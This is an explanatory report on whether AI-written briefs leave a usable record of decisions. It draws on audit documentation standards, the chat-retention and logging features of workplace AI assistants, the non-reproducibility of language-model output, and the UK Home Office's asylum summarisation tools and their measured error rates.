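# Do AI-written briefs leave a usable record of why decisions were made?

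## What makes a record of a decision usable?

A decision-support tool is software that informs a decision a person formally makes. Such tools predate today's AI and include credit scores and the alerts in hospital prescribing systems. Many now also draft text, and officials, clinicians, executives and caseworkers increasingly start from a brief, a short document written wholly or partly by AI that they read before deciding. A brief condenses files they may not have time to open, and it often ends with a recommendation.

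A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, usually drafts the brief. When someone types a request, the software searches a store of documents for matching passages. It copies the best-ranked ones into the model's input, along with instructions about length and format, and leaves out the rest. The model then writes the brief one word or word fragment at a time, picking each according to probabilities it computes from the input and what it has already written. It generates the reasons in the brief by the same process as the facts.

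An invented case, the bridge example, helps define the terms. A county engineer has to decide whether to close a road bridge after an inspector reports a crack in a girder. An AI tool retrieves the inspection report, a year of strain readings and a traffic forecast, and drafts a two-page brief that recommends keeping the bridge open under a weight limit. The engineer reads it, agrees and signs. Eighteen months later the crack has grown, and someone who was not involved in the decision wants to know why the bridge stayed open.

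### What the file may hold

That person might find several kinds of material. A log is an automatic, time-stamped list of what a system received, did and produced, such as a search at 9:14, eleven passages returned, a draft at 9:15 and a click on "approve" at 9:52. An audit trail links such logs with entries that people make, and protects both against unnoticed change, so that someone can reconstruct events. Stated reasons are those a person or a model gives, and they may differ from what produced the decision or the text. The decision record is the file that should show what someone decided, on what information and for what reasons, though it can draw on all of this material and still not show these things.

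A record of a decision is usable if a competent outsider can use it to reconstruct and challenge the decision without asking the people who made it. Challenging the decision is harder than reconstructing it, because it requires material that might count against the decision, and people assembling a file to support a decision have little reason to include such material. The outsider also can't rely on asking the decision-makers. In the invented bridge example, the engineer may have retired or forgotten by the time anyone opens the file, or may have a strong interest in one version of events.

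A complete log can be of almost no help in explaining why a decision was made. It can show that the engineer had the brief on her screen for thirty-seven minutes, but not whether she took in the paragraph about the crack. A memo, on the other hand, can give clear and persuasive reasons that have no visible connection to anything in the logs.

### Three meanings of "why"

Someone who asks why the bridge stayed open may want to know what caused the engineer to sign. The cause might have been the safety margin in the load calculation, the recommendation in the brief's first line, or the memory of complaints about the last closure. They may instead want to know whether the facts and the engineering rules justified keeping the bridge open, which doesn't depend on what the engineer was thinking. Or they may want to know who had the authority to decide, under what rule, and whether that person really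 exercised it.

One of these answers can easily be satisfactory when another is not. If the engineer signed without reading and the calculation happened to be sound, the decision had a good justification but a bad cause. The cause and justification may both be good and the decision still be invalid, as when she weighed everything carefully but the power to close bridges belonged to the state.

Some senses of "why" are easier to record than others. To record the authority for a decision, a file needs a name, a date and a reference to the rule that confers the power. A later reader can test a justification by redoing the calculation, provided the file contains the inputs. Cause is much harder to record because nobody observes it directly. Decision-makers can give an honest account of what caused their decision and still be mistaken, and a model's explanation of its own draft raises a similar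 difficulty. A file that explains a decision in one sense therefore shows little about the others, and much of the confusion about AI and accountability seems to come from treating a justification as a cause.

### Who opens the file

A successor wants to know what the previous engineer relied on and whether it still holds. An auditor asks whether people followed the procedure and whether evidence supports the conclusion. A court asks whether the decision was lawful on what the decision-maker knew or should have known at the time. The person whom the decision affects, say a haulier whose lorries can no longer cross the invented bridge, asks what the county decided about him, on what information, and what he could say to change it. (Which of these readers the law entitles to see the file is a separate matter.)

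People easily forget that the decision-maker may herself read the record a year later. She will want to know what she believed before she learned the outcome. Her memory is unreliable on this, so only material written at the time of the decision can help her.

### A definition from auditing

Financial auditors have a written test for what such readers need, and it carries over well to other decisions. It comes from *AS 1215* (2004), the audit documentation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies on US securities markets. The file must hold enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" (the particular audit) to understand what procedures the team carried out, when, how extensively and with what results, what evidence it obtained, and what conclusions it reached. The outside auditor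 must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both.

As the energy company Enron's financial troubles became public in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, instructed employees to destroy documents under the firm's retention policy, according to Chief Justice Rehnquist's 2005 opinion overturning the firm's criminal conviction. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 directed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to make auditors keep, for at least seven years, papers detailed enough to support their conclusions. The board adopted the standard in June 2004.

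In the appendix explaining its reasons for *AS 1215* (2004), the PCAOB traced the test to the rules for government audits, where experienced auditors had long reviewed audits in which they took no part. Some commenters thought that only a senior partner with many years of experience could follow a whole audit file. The board settled on someone with a reasonable understanding of auditing who has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues. For the invented bridge, the equivalent would be a bridge engineer from another county, not the haulier, so a record can pass the test even if the person it concerns can't understand it. AS 1215 offers the haulier little, because its examples of readers include new team members, successor auditors, inspectors and advisers in a takeover, but not the investors who depend on the audit.

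Timing is part of the definition. The auditor must finish the work, and supervisors must finish their reviews, before the firm releases the report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the complete and final file. The limit was 45 days until the board shortened it in amendments published in the Federal Register (2024). The 14-day limit applied first to the largest firms, for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to the rest a year later. After the deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file, and every addition must include its date, its author's name and the reason for it. The version of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026 keeps both the outsider test and the 14-day limit.

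Paperwork completed late is weak evidence. The PCAOB argued that people find it very hard to reconstruct work months or years afterwards, as staff leave and memories fade. Its first draft borrowed a rule from California that presumed undocumented work had not been done unless the auditor could prove otherwise. Commenters objected that courts might adopt the presumption, and that an auditor who could not rely on oral explanation alone would have no real way to rebut it. The board dropped the presumption, but an auditor with a gap in the file must still produce other persuasive evidence that the work was done. An oral explanation may clarify the written record but cannot replace it. The board also said that initials beside each step of an audit plan should not generally be the only proof that someone carried out the step. The same concern applies directly to any system whose main trace of human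 review is a click on "approve".

AS 1215 also requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, had considered the same issue a year earlier. Its *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003) describes the original proposal, which covered any material that might "cast doubt" on the auditor's conclusions. The accounting firm Ernst & Young replied that this could mean keeping every passing error, even mistakes in addition. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell feared that it would deter auditors from asking legitimate questions. But an association of state accountancy boards reported that lawyers from state attorneys general often complained of receiving only the documents that supported the final report. The SEC narrowed the duty to information on significant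 matters that is inconsistent with the conclusion, including records of how colleagues resolved differences of judgement.

That compromise deals with the objection about volume but does less about deterrence. A colleague who knows that a critical memo will stay on file for seven years may prefer to telephone instead. The PCAOB partly addresses this by saying that a team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. The 2004 wording, printed in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 3* (2004), required a record of disagreements but lacked both that instruction and the requirement to explain how the team resolved them.

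The PCAOB pointed out that the SEC's rule requires auditors to retain existing documents, while its own standard, AS 1215, requires them to create documents that otherwise might not exist. A retention rule will preserve the logs an AI tool can produce automatically, but it won't preserve the engineer's reasons for accepting the brief on the invented bridge unless she, or someone who asks her, writes them down.

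AS 1215 is only a partial model for decision records. It does not require auditors to record each interim conclusion, and it generally lets them discard superseded drafts, because early views may rest on incomplete information. This is sensible for an audit, which aims to show that a conclusion has support and who takes responsibility for it. In the terms used above, the standard secures justification and authority but covers cause only in part. Suppose the AI tool's first draft on the invented bridge recommended closure, and the engineer asked for another. An outsider trying to find out why she decided as she did would very much want to see the first draft. The board's rule would require keeping it if it contained significant information at odds with the final decision, but arguably not if it was just an early view.

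The board also developed the standard through consultation, including a public roundtable in 2003 and 38 comment letters, and defended it by argument. The standard is a considered professional convention, not experimental proof that such files let outsiders find the truth. Its drafters also did not have language models in mind. The nearest provision requires auditors to see that the work of specialists, such as appraisers and actuaries, is adequately documented before relying on it. The same principle could plausibly cover an AI-written brief, though an auditor can question an appraiser about a valuation in a way that they cannot question a model's output. The matter is open even within auditing. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that board member George Botic invited views on whether audit standards need updating as AI spreads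 through financial reporting and audits.

### Six questions to put to any record

An audit ends in an opinion on accounts, whereas most consequential decisions are choices between courses of action. Adapted for such decisions, the outsider test becomes six questions, some taken almost directly from AS 1215 and others based on it more loosely.

1. What did the decision-maker know? The PCAOB requires auditors to identify the items they inspected precisely enough for someone else to find them, for instance every 40th invoice starting with number 452. For a brief, this means the documents and versions that the tool retrieved, and which of them the decision-maker opened. It also calls for provenance, the traceable origin of a statement: its source and each change made on the way.

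2. What did the brief leave out? The duty to keep contradicting information points this way, but it covers only information that the auditor has identified. If the search on the invented bridge missed an older inspection report, nobody identified it, and a file could meet the auditing rule without a trace of the omission.

3. Which options did the decision-maker consider? AS 1215 has no such heading. The closest precedent is an example from the SEC, which wanted auditors to keep records of discussions with a company's audit committee about alternative accounting methods. For the bridge the options might include full closure, a single lane, or a weight limit with weekly measurements.

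4. Who decided? The auditing rule asks for the people who did the work and those who reviewed it, with dates. A record involving AI has to separate more roles, because one party may write the prompt, a model the draft, and a third person the signature.

5. For what reasons? Auditors must document the basis for their conclusions, and the more judgement a matter takes, the more they should write. An estimate needs fuller reasons than a sum.

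6. What would have changed the decision? No paragraph of AS 1215 asks this, although auditors must record significant changes in their assessment of risk and what they did in response. The question earns its place because it makes stated reasons testable. If the engineer in the invented example had written on the day that she would close the bridge once the crack passed a given length, a later reader could set that figure beside the measurements she already had.

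## What does an AI-written brief leave on file, and what is lost?

How many of these six questions a reader can answer from a file depends on what people and software saved while producing the brief. In the invented bridge example, the county's folder on the bridge holds 40 documents. The engineer asks the tool to summarise the bridge's condition and propose a weight limit that would let it stay open. The tool runs several searches, retrieves 12 of the 40 documents and drafts a brief that cites 7 of them. It misses a short inspection memo reporting that the crack has grown since the previous visit. The memo is a scan that gives the bridge's structure number instead of its name, so it matches the searches poorly. The engineer trims the draft, sends it to two colleagues, discusses it with them at a meeting and keeps the bridge open with a weight limit.

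Each stage leaves a different trace, and different parties hold these traces, though nobody is hiding anything. The table shows the usual arrangement when an employer rents an assistant from a software company and connects it to the employer's own documents.

| Stage | Possible trace | Who holds it | Does it survive by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Text of the prompt | Employer, on the vendor's servers; the user can often delete it | Usually, until someone deletes it or a time limit passes |
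| Pool of sources | The folder | Employer | The files do, but a list of what the folder held that day does not |
| Retrieval | Log entry for each file the tool opened | Employer, through the vendor's administration pages | Often for months, seldom for years |
| Hidden instructions | Set-up of the assistant; the vendor's standing instructions | Employer for its own part, vendor for the rest | Uncertain, and customers rarely see the vendor's part |
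| Model version and settings | Name and version in some logs | Vendor, sometimes employer | Varies by product |
| Draft | Text of the answer | As for the question | Depends on which feature wrote it |
| Human edits | Version history | Employer | Only if people edit in software that saves versions |
| Circulated version | Email or shared file | Employer and recipients | Usually, under ordinary filing rules |
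| Decision | Signature or click | Employer | The act does, but the thinking behind it does not |

People can easily overlook the set of documents the tool could search. The county keeps its documents, but staff add, move and replace them. Eighteen months later, nobody may be able to tell which 40 documents the tool could search on the day it wrote the brief, or whether the engineer's account had permission to open the memo.

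### What three workplace assistants keep

Microsoft 365 Copilot stores prompts and answers in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. According to Microsoft's retention guidance, compliance staff can search this folder with eDiscovery software, which finds electronic evidence. The messages generally stay there unless the user deletes the chat or asks for her whole history to be deleted. An employer can set a policy that preserves the text even after she deletes it, or one that erases everything after a fixed time. Microsoft presents both as normal uses of the feature. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* warns that organisations that launch the assistant without a policy risk losing material they may need for audits or lawsuits.

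A separate audit log records the circumstances of each exchange. Microsoft lists the log's common fields, which include the user, the time, the application, the model's name and version, and every file or email that Copilot accessed for the answer. The log runs automatically if the employer has auditing switched on. It doesn't contain the text of the exchange. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, directs investigators to the mailbox for that. The listed fields don't distinguish the files an answer cites from those Copilot only read, and the entries identify whole files rather than the passages that reached the model.

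The log may also disappear long before the text does. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, a third-party guide, says audit data is kept for up to 180 days, or 365 with Microsoft's E5 licence. If the invented county used Copilot on those terms, an outsider looking after eighteen months might find the prompt and the brief with its seven citations, but the log entry naming all 12 documents would have expired.

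Some of Copilot's material is stored outside both places. Copilot Pages, which are AI-generated documents that users can edit, are stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and davidrobbins notes that a legal hold on the mailbox does not cover them. Copilot also saves "memories", which are information about a user that it can use in later chats. No retention policy or legal hold covers these memories. If the engineer once told Copilot that she likes short briefs with a firm recommendation, that preference could shape a draft and be gone by the time anyone asks about it.

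Google, by contrast, keeps conversations in the Gemini app at work for 18 months by default, according to its *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, though an administrator can choose 3 or 36 months or turn history off. Google's archiving tool, Vault, can keep them longer, but it gained retention rules and legal holds for the Gemini app only in June 2026 (Google, 2026). According to Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault*, the setting is "No default retention" until an administrator creates a default rule. Without such a rule, a user may be able to permanently delete a chat or have a temporary one that never enters her history. Google turned on both deletion and temporary chats by default (Google, 2026).

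What survives also depends on which Gemini feature the engineer uses. The new Vault rules don't apply to "Help me write", the drafting feature inside Gmail and Google Docs, because Google does not retain those exchanges in the same way. According to Google's *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings*, administrators can set chats with Gemini inside Workspace applications to be deleted after 90, 540 or 1,080 days or never, or they can let users choose. The activity log described in Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* records who did what, when and in which application. Google's published list of the log's attributes, which it calls incomplete, includes neither the text of the prompt nor the model version. Google Drive records each file that Gemini accesses in a separate log.

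ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them or the employer's policy removes them, and temporary chats for up to 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. In Enterprise workspaces, some uploaded files that the user has not saved to her library can expire after 48 hours, regardless of how long the chat is kept. If she uploads documents instead of connecting a folder, the brief could therefore remain after ChatGPT's copies of its sources are gone. Enterprise customers can also use a compliance log that nobody can alter, but it lasts only 30 days. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* tells customers who need it longer to download it continuously and store it themselves.

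Staff turnover also matters, since the engineer may have retired. When Copilot users leave and their employer deletes their accounts, Microsoft moves messages subject to retention into an inactive mailbox, where investigators can still search them. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the employer's policy determines how long a former employee's chats are kept. OpenAI gives 90 days, 180 days and indefinite storage as examples.

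Hidden instructions are the thinnest part of the record. An employer can keep those its own staff wrote. But none of the log fields that Microsoft and Google publish is for the vendor's standing instructions, or for the settings that govern how much chance enters the choice of words. (Whether a public body must keep prompts as official records is a separate, legal question.)

### The best case for AI drafting

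A well-configured assistant can still leave a better record than most human drafting did. If a junior colleague had written the brief on the invented bridge, the file would probably hold his final text and perhaps a list of references. Nobody would have logged which of the 40 documents he opened, which he put aside, or how the engineer worded her request over the phone. His first draft would very likely have been lost too.

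Software can capture much of this automatically. For ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI describes a time-stamped record of conversations, uploaded files, stored memories and the configuration of customised assistants. With the retrieval log and a dated list of the folder's contents, an outsider could identify the 28 of 40 documents that weren't retrieved, read them and find the memo in an afternoon. If the junior colleague had never opened the memo, the outsider would have no log to compare with the list.

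However, this advantage depends on someone choosing the settings before anyone knows that the decision will matter. IT Brief UK reports that in Gemini Enterprise, a separate Google product, administrators must switch on prompt and response logging before they can collect the exact words. Vendors' pages describe what customers can save but don't show how many do. Many of these features are also new. Google (2024) introduced the Drive entries for files that Gemini accesses, Google (2025) announced a similar entry for Gmail messages, and Google (2026) brought audit logs to its Gemini Notebook tool only in September 2026. Briefs from before those dates will have thinner records whatever the employer now decides. Employers can also ask a junior colleague what he remembers, which they can't do with a log.

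### What the finished brief cannot show

If only the brief survives, an outsider sees seven citations and nothing of the other 33 documents. The model received five of those but didn't use them, and they may have been irrelevant or contradicted the brief's conclusion. It never received the remaining 28, including the memo. An outsider may therefore not be able to tell whether the brief draws on everything relevant or missed the most important page in the folder.

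Even the citations are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model can write a sentence that no retrieved document supports. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, tested a working assistant that answers questions from product documentation, planning its own searches and deciding when to stop. A second model, acting as judge, found support in the retrieved documents for 82.9% of the claims in its answers, compared with 95.7% for a simpler version that searched only once. The assistant that planned its own searches scored higher for completeness, at 97.0% against 74.4%, so its answers were fuller but less well supported. The researchers did not check the judge against human ratings, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

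Rejected drafts are also missing from the finished document. If the engineer asked for three versions and used the last, a saved chat may hold all three, but it won't include changes she made after pasting the text into a word processor. Hopkins, in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, argues from his experience in British policing and investigations that such corrections usually leave no trace. An organisation then can't tell a reliable tool from a poor one whose mistakes careful staff keep fixing. He offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible. Unrecorded edits can also make a tool look worse than it is. An engineer who trims a draft to fit two pages may cut the sentence that expressed doubt, and a later reader will blame the tool for overconfidence.

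The wording of the request can exclude options before the model writes anything. In the invented example, the engineer asked for a weight limit that would let the bridge stay open, so the brief compares several limits and never discusses closure. A later reader could easily assume that closure had been considered and rejected, and would need to see the prompt to learn otherwise.

The software that drafted the brief also has no record of what was said in the meeting. A colleague may have reminded the engineer how angrily hauliers had reacted to the last closure, or she may have answered from memory when someone asked about crack growth. Some employers now use an AI assistant to take meeting notes, but that would give the outsider another machine-written summary to assess.

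Read alone, the invented brief only partly answers the six questions. It names seven documents, which is some evidence of what the engineer knew, but it can't show that she opened any of them. It doesn't show what it left out, and it covers only one kind of option, a weight limit. It gives the tool's stated reasons, which are hers only if she adopted them. The approval form, not the brief, names her as the person who decided, and nothing in the brief indicates what would have changed her mind.

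### Why running the prompt again gives a different brief

An investigator who finds the saved prompt may want to rerun it to see what the engineer saw, but she will get a new brief, for several largely unrelated reasons.

Chance is the most familiar source of variation. The software usually draws each next word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one. Developers can sometimes also repeat the same draws by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates them. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling.

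Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical text either, because computers round the numbers they add. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 0.1. The order of additions inside a model therefore affects the result very slightly. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change that order. If two candidate words are almost tied, other customers' requests can therefore change which one the model picks.

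For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers gave one open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but each word depends on those before it, so small differences can lead to larger ones. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared word probabilities across several kinds of chip. The variation was negligible where one word was nearly certain and significant where the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8. Text is therefore least repeatable where no word is strongly favoured, and in a brief that could include the choice between "monitor"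 and "close".

This particular problem has a technical solution. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts with modified software that keeps the order of additions fixed. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. But whoever runs the servers has to make that change, so a county that rents its assistant can't make it itself.

Searching causes more trouble than rounding. Gupta and colleagues put each of 739 questions to their assistant ten times, with the same model, documents and settings. It found the correct page at least once for 69.4% of the questions but in all ten runs for only 50.9%, so for nearly one question in five, finding the page depended on chance. About a quarter of all pairs of answers to the same question differed in substance, according to the judging model. The largest share of those pairs, 43.9%, first diverged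 at retrieval, often because one run sent out more searches than the other. In 185 pairs, the answers contradicted each other on a fact even though the searches had been the same. These figures come from one system and one kind of question, and an answer can be right even if the assistant doesn't find the expected page. But the conditions were more favourable than any investigator will have, because nothing changed between runs.

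Research tools that search the open web can vary far more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent one cybersecurity question to Google's Deep Research ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of web addresses that both cited by the number that either cited. The median was just over 0.01, which means that two typical reports, each citing 79 addresses, would share about two. The overlap in the organisations, products and other names they mentioned was higher, at 0.12. An investigator who reran a brief of this kind would have almost no chance of recovering its list of sources, though different pages may support the same claim, and one prompt on one product can't establish a general rate.

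After eighteen months the document collection will have changed as well. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) tested the retrieval step on its own. Two of the largest effects on results came from adding new documents and from changing the embedding model, which turns passages into numbers that software can compare. The core search algorithms could return identical results every time. This fits with what Gupta and colleagues found, because their assistant varied in what it searched for. A county could probably repeat the retrieval step if it had frozen a copy of its index and saved the exact searches, but it could not if it had saved only the prompt.

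Vendors also withdraw old models, and the customer then can't run the one that drafted the brief, even if a log records its exact name and version. Asking a newer model why the original draft omitted the memo would only produce new text, and even the original model's explanation would be doubtful evidence.

Fresh runs can still help the county decide whether to rely on the tool for other bridges. If the tool misses the memo in eight runs out of ten, the county has reason to be cautious. But it won't know whether the tool found the memo on the day the engineer signed unless someone kept that day's retrieval log.

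## What has happened where AI-written text feeds real decisions?

Vendors' documentation describes what an employer could keep, but public bodies that already use AI-written text when making decisions give clearer evidence of what outsiders can find out in practice. The fullest evidence concerns the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which decides asylum claims. Applicants explain in an interview why they fear returning to their country. The caseworker who decides the claim has to weigh the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, together with information about conditions in that country.

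The ministry has given caseworkers two tools for this. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) uses a language model to condense the transcript into a short document, which is a brief in the sense used here. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat tool that finds and summarises material in the ministry's notes on individual countries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), based on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both tools write new text, so either can leave out or reframe a fact that matters to the claim.

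### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried ACS in two eight-week phases in 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each time 15 others worked without it for comparison. All came from two units that happened to be available. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to get through the transcript, which implies roughly 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

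Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search for its source, and some said they saved little time for this reason.

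The ministry also ran its usual quality assessment on a sample of decisions from both groups. Similar shares passed, and reviewers attributed none of the failures to the tool. The ministry concluded that ACS had neither improved nor harmed decisions. It reached the same conclusion about APS, which saved 37 minutes per case in a separate pilot.

### What those findings rest on

A widely repeated result is that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The Home Office does not say how many people this represents, but the figure appears to come from the survey after the first phase, which 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered, since six out of 26 is 23%. The other percentages also fit a total of 26: 77% (20 people) said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, 65% (17) wanted to go on using the tool, and 42% (11) thought it gave the right amount of information. In the second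 phase, six of the 45 caseworkers replied, and the Home Office left their answers out.

Both sides have since read too much into this figure. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris (2026), then the minister responsible for asylum, gave the 9% and then the 23% in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament. But the 23% measures lack of confidence, not errors, so it leaves out caseworkers who fully trusted a wrong summary. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for the tools' suspension, reports that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence but does not mention how few had answered.

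The ministry's finding that the summaries did not influence decisions is weaker still. It rests on 11 interviews, in which no caseworker felt swayed by a summary. People often don't notice anchoring, the pull of a first figure or recommendation on a later judgement, so the caseworkers' reports are poor evidence that it didn't happen.

The design also left very little chance to observe overreliance (accepting AI output when it is wrong), because specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be wrong. The pilot compared decisions made without AI against decisions made with summaries that experts had checked first, so it could not show what a caseworker does with a bad one. The quality review has the same limitation, and the ministry did not publish how many decisions it sampled.

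The ministry also looked for unequal outcomes, but the numbers were too small to test most characteristics, and it reported a comparison only for the most common nationality. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the ministry knows how the faulty 9% were spread across nationalities, languages or degrees of complexity. The error rate could be much higher than average for some groups, such as interviews conducted through an interpreter in a less common language.

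The ministry called the pilots small and recommended fixing the known limitations before any full rollout and doing a full evaluation after deployment. It is unclear whether the ministry fixed the missing references. In March 2026, a month before the rollout, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) still listed the inability to cross-reference a summary among the tool's failings, though the barristers who wrote it were working from public information.

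### Live use since April 2026

When ACS went live on 27 April 2026, caseworkers had already been using APS since July 2025. On 28 April, Norris told Parliament that nobody could use ACS to decide a claim, because caseworkers must first read all the evidence specific to the claimant. The ministry's routine quality checks include whether caseworkers considered every document.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, compares this assurance with the pilot's main result. The 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing the transcript, so he argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is a strong challenge to the assurance but doesn't quite contradict it, because a caseworker might read the whole transcript once and later use the summary to refresh her memory before writing the decision. Some pilot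 users did describe the summary as a refresher, but the published evaluation doesn't separate first readings from later ones, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

A duty to read the transcript is also different from a duty to check the summary against it. Alsherif and Deen report that caseworkers have no obligation to check the tools' output against the source. Someone could read all 50 pages, find nothing that contradicts the summary, and still write the decision around the points the summary included.

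The best evidence on live accuracy comes from the ministry's own specialists, who checked 203 summaries between April and July. Illingworth, citing the ministry's replies to freedom of information requests, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that failed or that a reviewer flagged went to a second review. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of the 56 summaries examined at that stage failed. Those 30 are about 15% of the 203 summaries checked.

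The pilot and live reviews used different tests, which weakens Open Rights Group's comparison of the two, in which it treats both 22% and 15% as significantly worse than the pilot's 9%. In the pilot, specialists withdrew a summary if it was inaccurate or had missing information. In live use, a summary fails if reviewers find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. It also isn't publicly known how the ministry chose the 203. If it chose them at random, the 15% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. That would be precise enough to suggest a real problem, but not to measure a decline since 2024.

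A summary can pass the new test even if it omits important facts. According to Illingworth, reviewers score five criteria. One of them, relevance, measures whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a poor relevance score can't by itself make a summary fail. For example, a summary might accurately report that an applicant attended protests and was arrested, but leave out her statement that police later came looking for her at her sister's house. That summary could still pass because it is consistent with the transcript and helps orient a caseworker.

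Another Open Rights Group figure, that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, depends on an estimate. The ministry hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the calculation uses the ministry's average caseload of 17,515 a month, or about 70,000 over four months. If the tool wrote only 7,000 summaries, the share would be nearly 3%. Checking 203 summaries is enough to measure the error rate reasonably well in either case, but it doesn't protect applicants. In the pilot, specialists stopped every faulty summary they found, whereas in live use the great majority of summaries reach a caseworker without any expert having read them.

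Caseworkers don't seem to be filling that gap. Illingworth found that their inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months. He rightly warns that voluntary channels always miss a great deal. Still, the specialists found 30 unfit summaries in a sample of 203, and caseworkers handled far more than that. Unless the sample was unusually bad, most faulty summaries went unnoticed or unreported, and the ministry has no record that anything was wrong with them.

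APS has even less supervision. In April Norris said specialists were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

The promised gains in speed haven't shown up in the overall figures. Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims all affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions down, but ministers can't cite them as proof of the pilot's savings.

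### What applicants and outsiders can see

Applicants may correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary that a caseworker reads. The ministry doesn't tell them that the summary exists, as Turley acknowledged in an August letter that Illingworth quotes. Applicants are the people most likely to notice a fact missing from the summary, since they know what they said and why it mattered.

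The Home Office has also refused to disclose the prompt that controls how ACS summarises. Neither tool appears in the public register where British departments describe their algorithms. Illingworth quotes the ministry's explanation that development began before registration became mandatory and that staff are completing the records "retrospectively". He adds that other public bodies, including the courts service and the schools inspectorate, have already registered their own summarising tools. The ministry plans no independent audit because it considers the tools to be at an early stage, although every asylum caseworker now has them.

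The barristers Open Rights Group commissioned concluded that the ministry's use of the tools was probably unlawful. Open Rights Group said the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges" by applicants, but no such case appears to have been reported by late October 2026. A public inspection may come first. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays WIRED's report that the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year. The inspector would not confirm any topic, but recalled finding last year that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". A Home Office spokesperson repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and said the ministry had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

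For now, a lawyer who opens a refused applicant's file would have the transcript and the decision letter. The Home Office evaluation doesn't mention whether the summary is kept with them. If it is, the lawyer could compare it with the transcript and find what it left out, but couldn't tell whether the caseworker had noticed the omission. If it isn't, the lawyer would have no reason to look for omissions. When a fact is missing from the decision letter, the caseworker may have read it and thought it unimportant, or may never have noticed it because the summary didn't mention it.

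AI could summarise a claim once before it is refused and again on appeal. Immigration judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to outline cases, summarise bundles of evidence and fill in decision templates, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. They may not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their judgments.

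### When the AI text is the record

An asylum case at least has a transcript to compare with the summary, but in social work AI-written text often becomes the official record, which other people rely on for years. A transcription tool records a visit or meeting, turns the speech into text and can draft the case note or assessment. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) reports that one such tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that published a study of these tools in February 2026.

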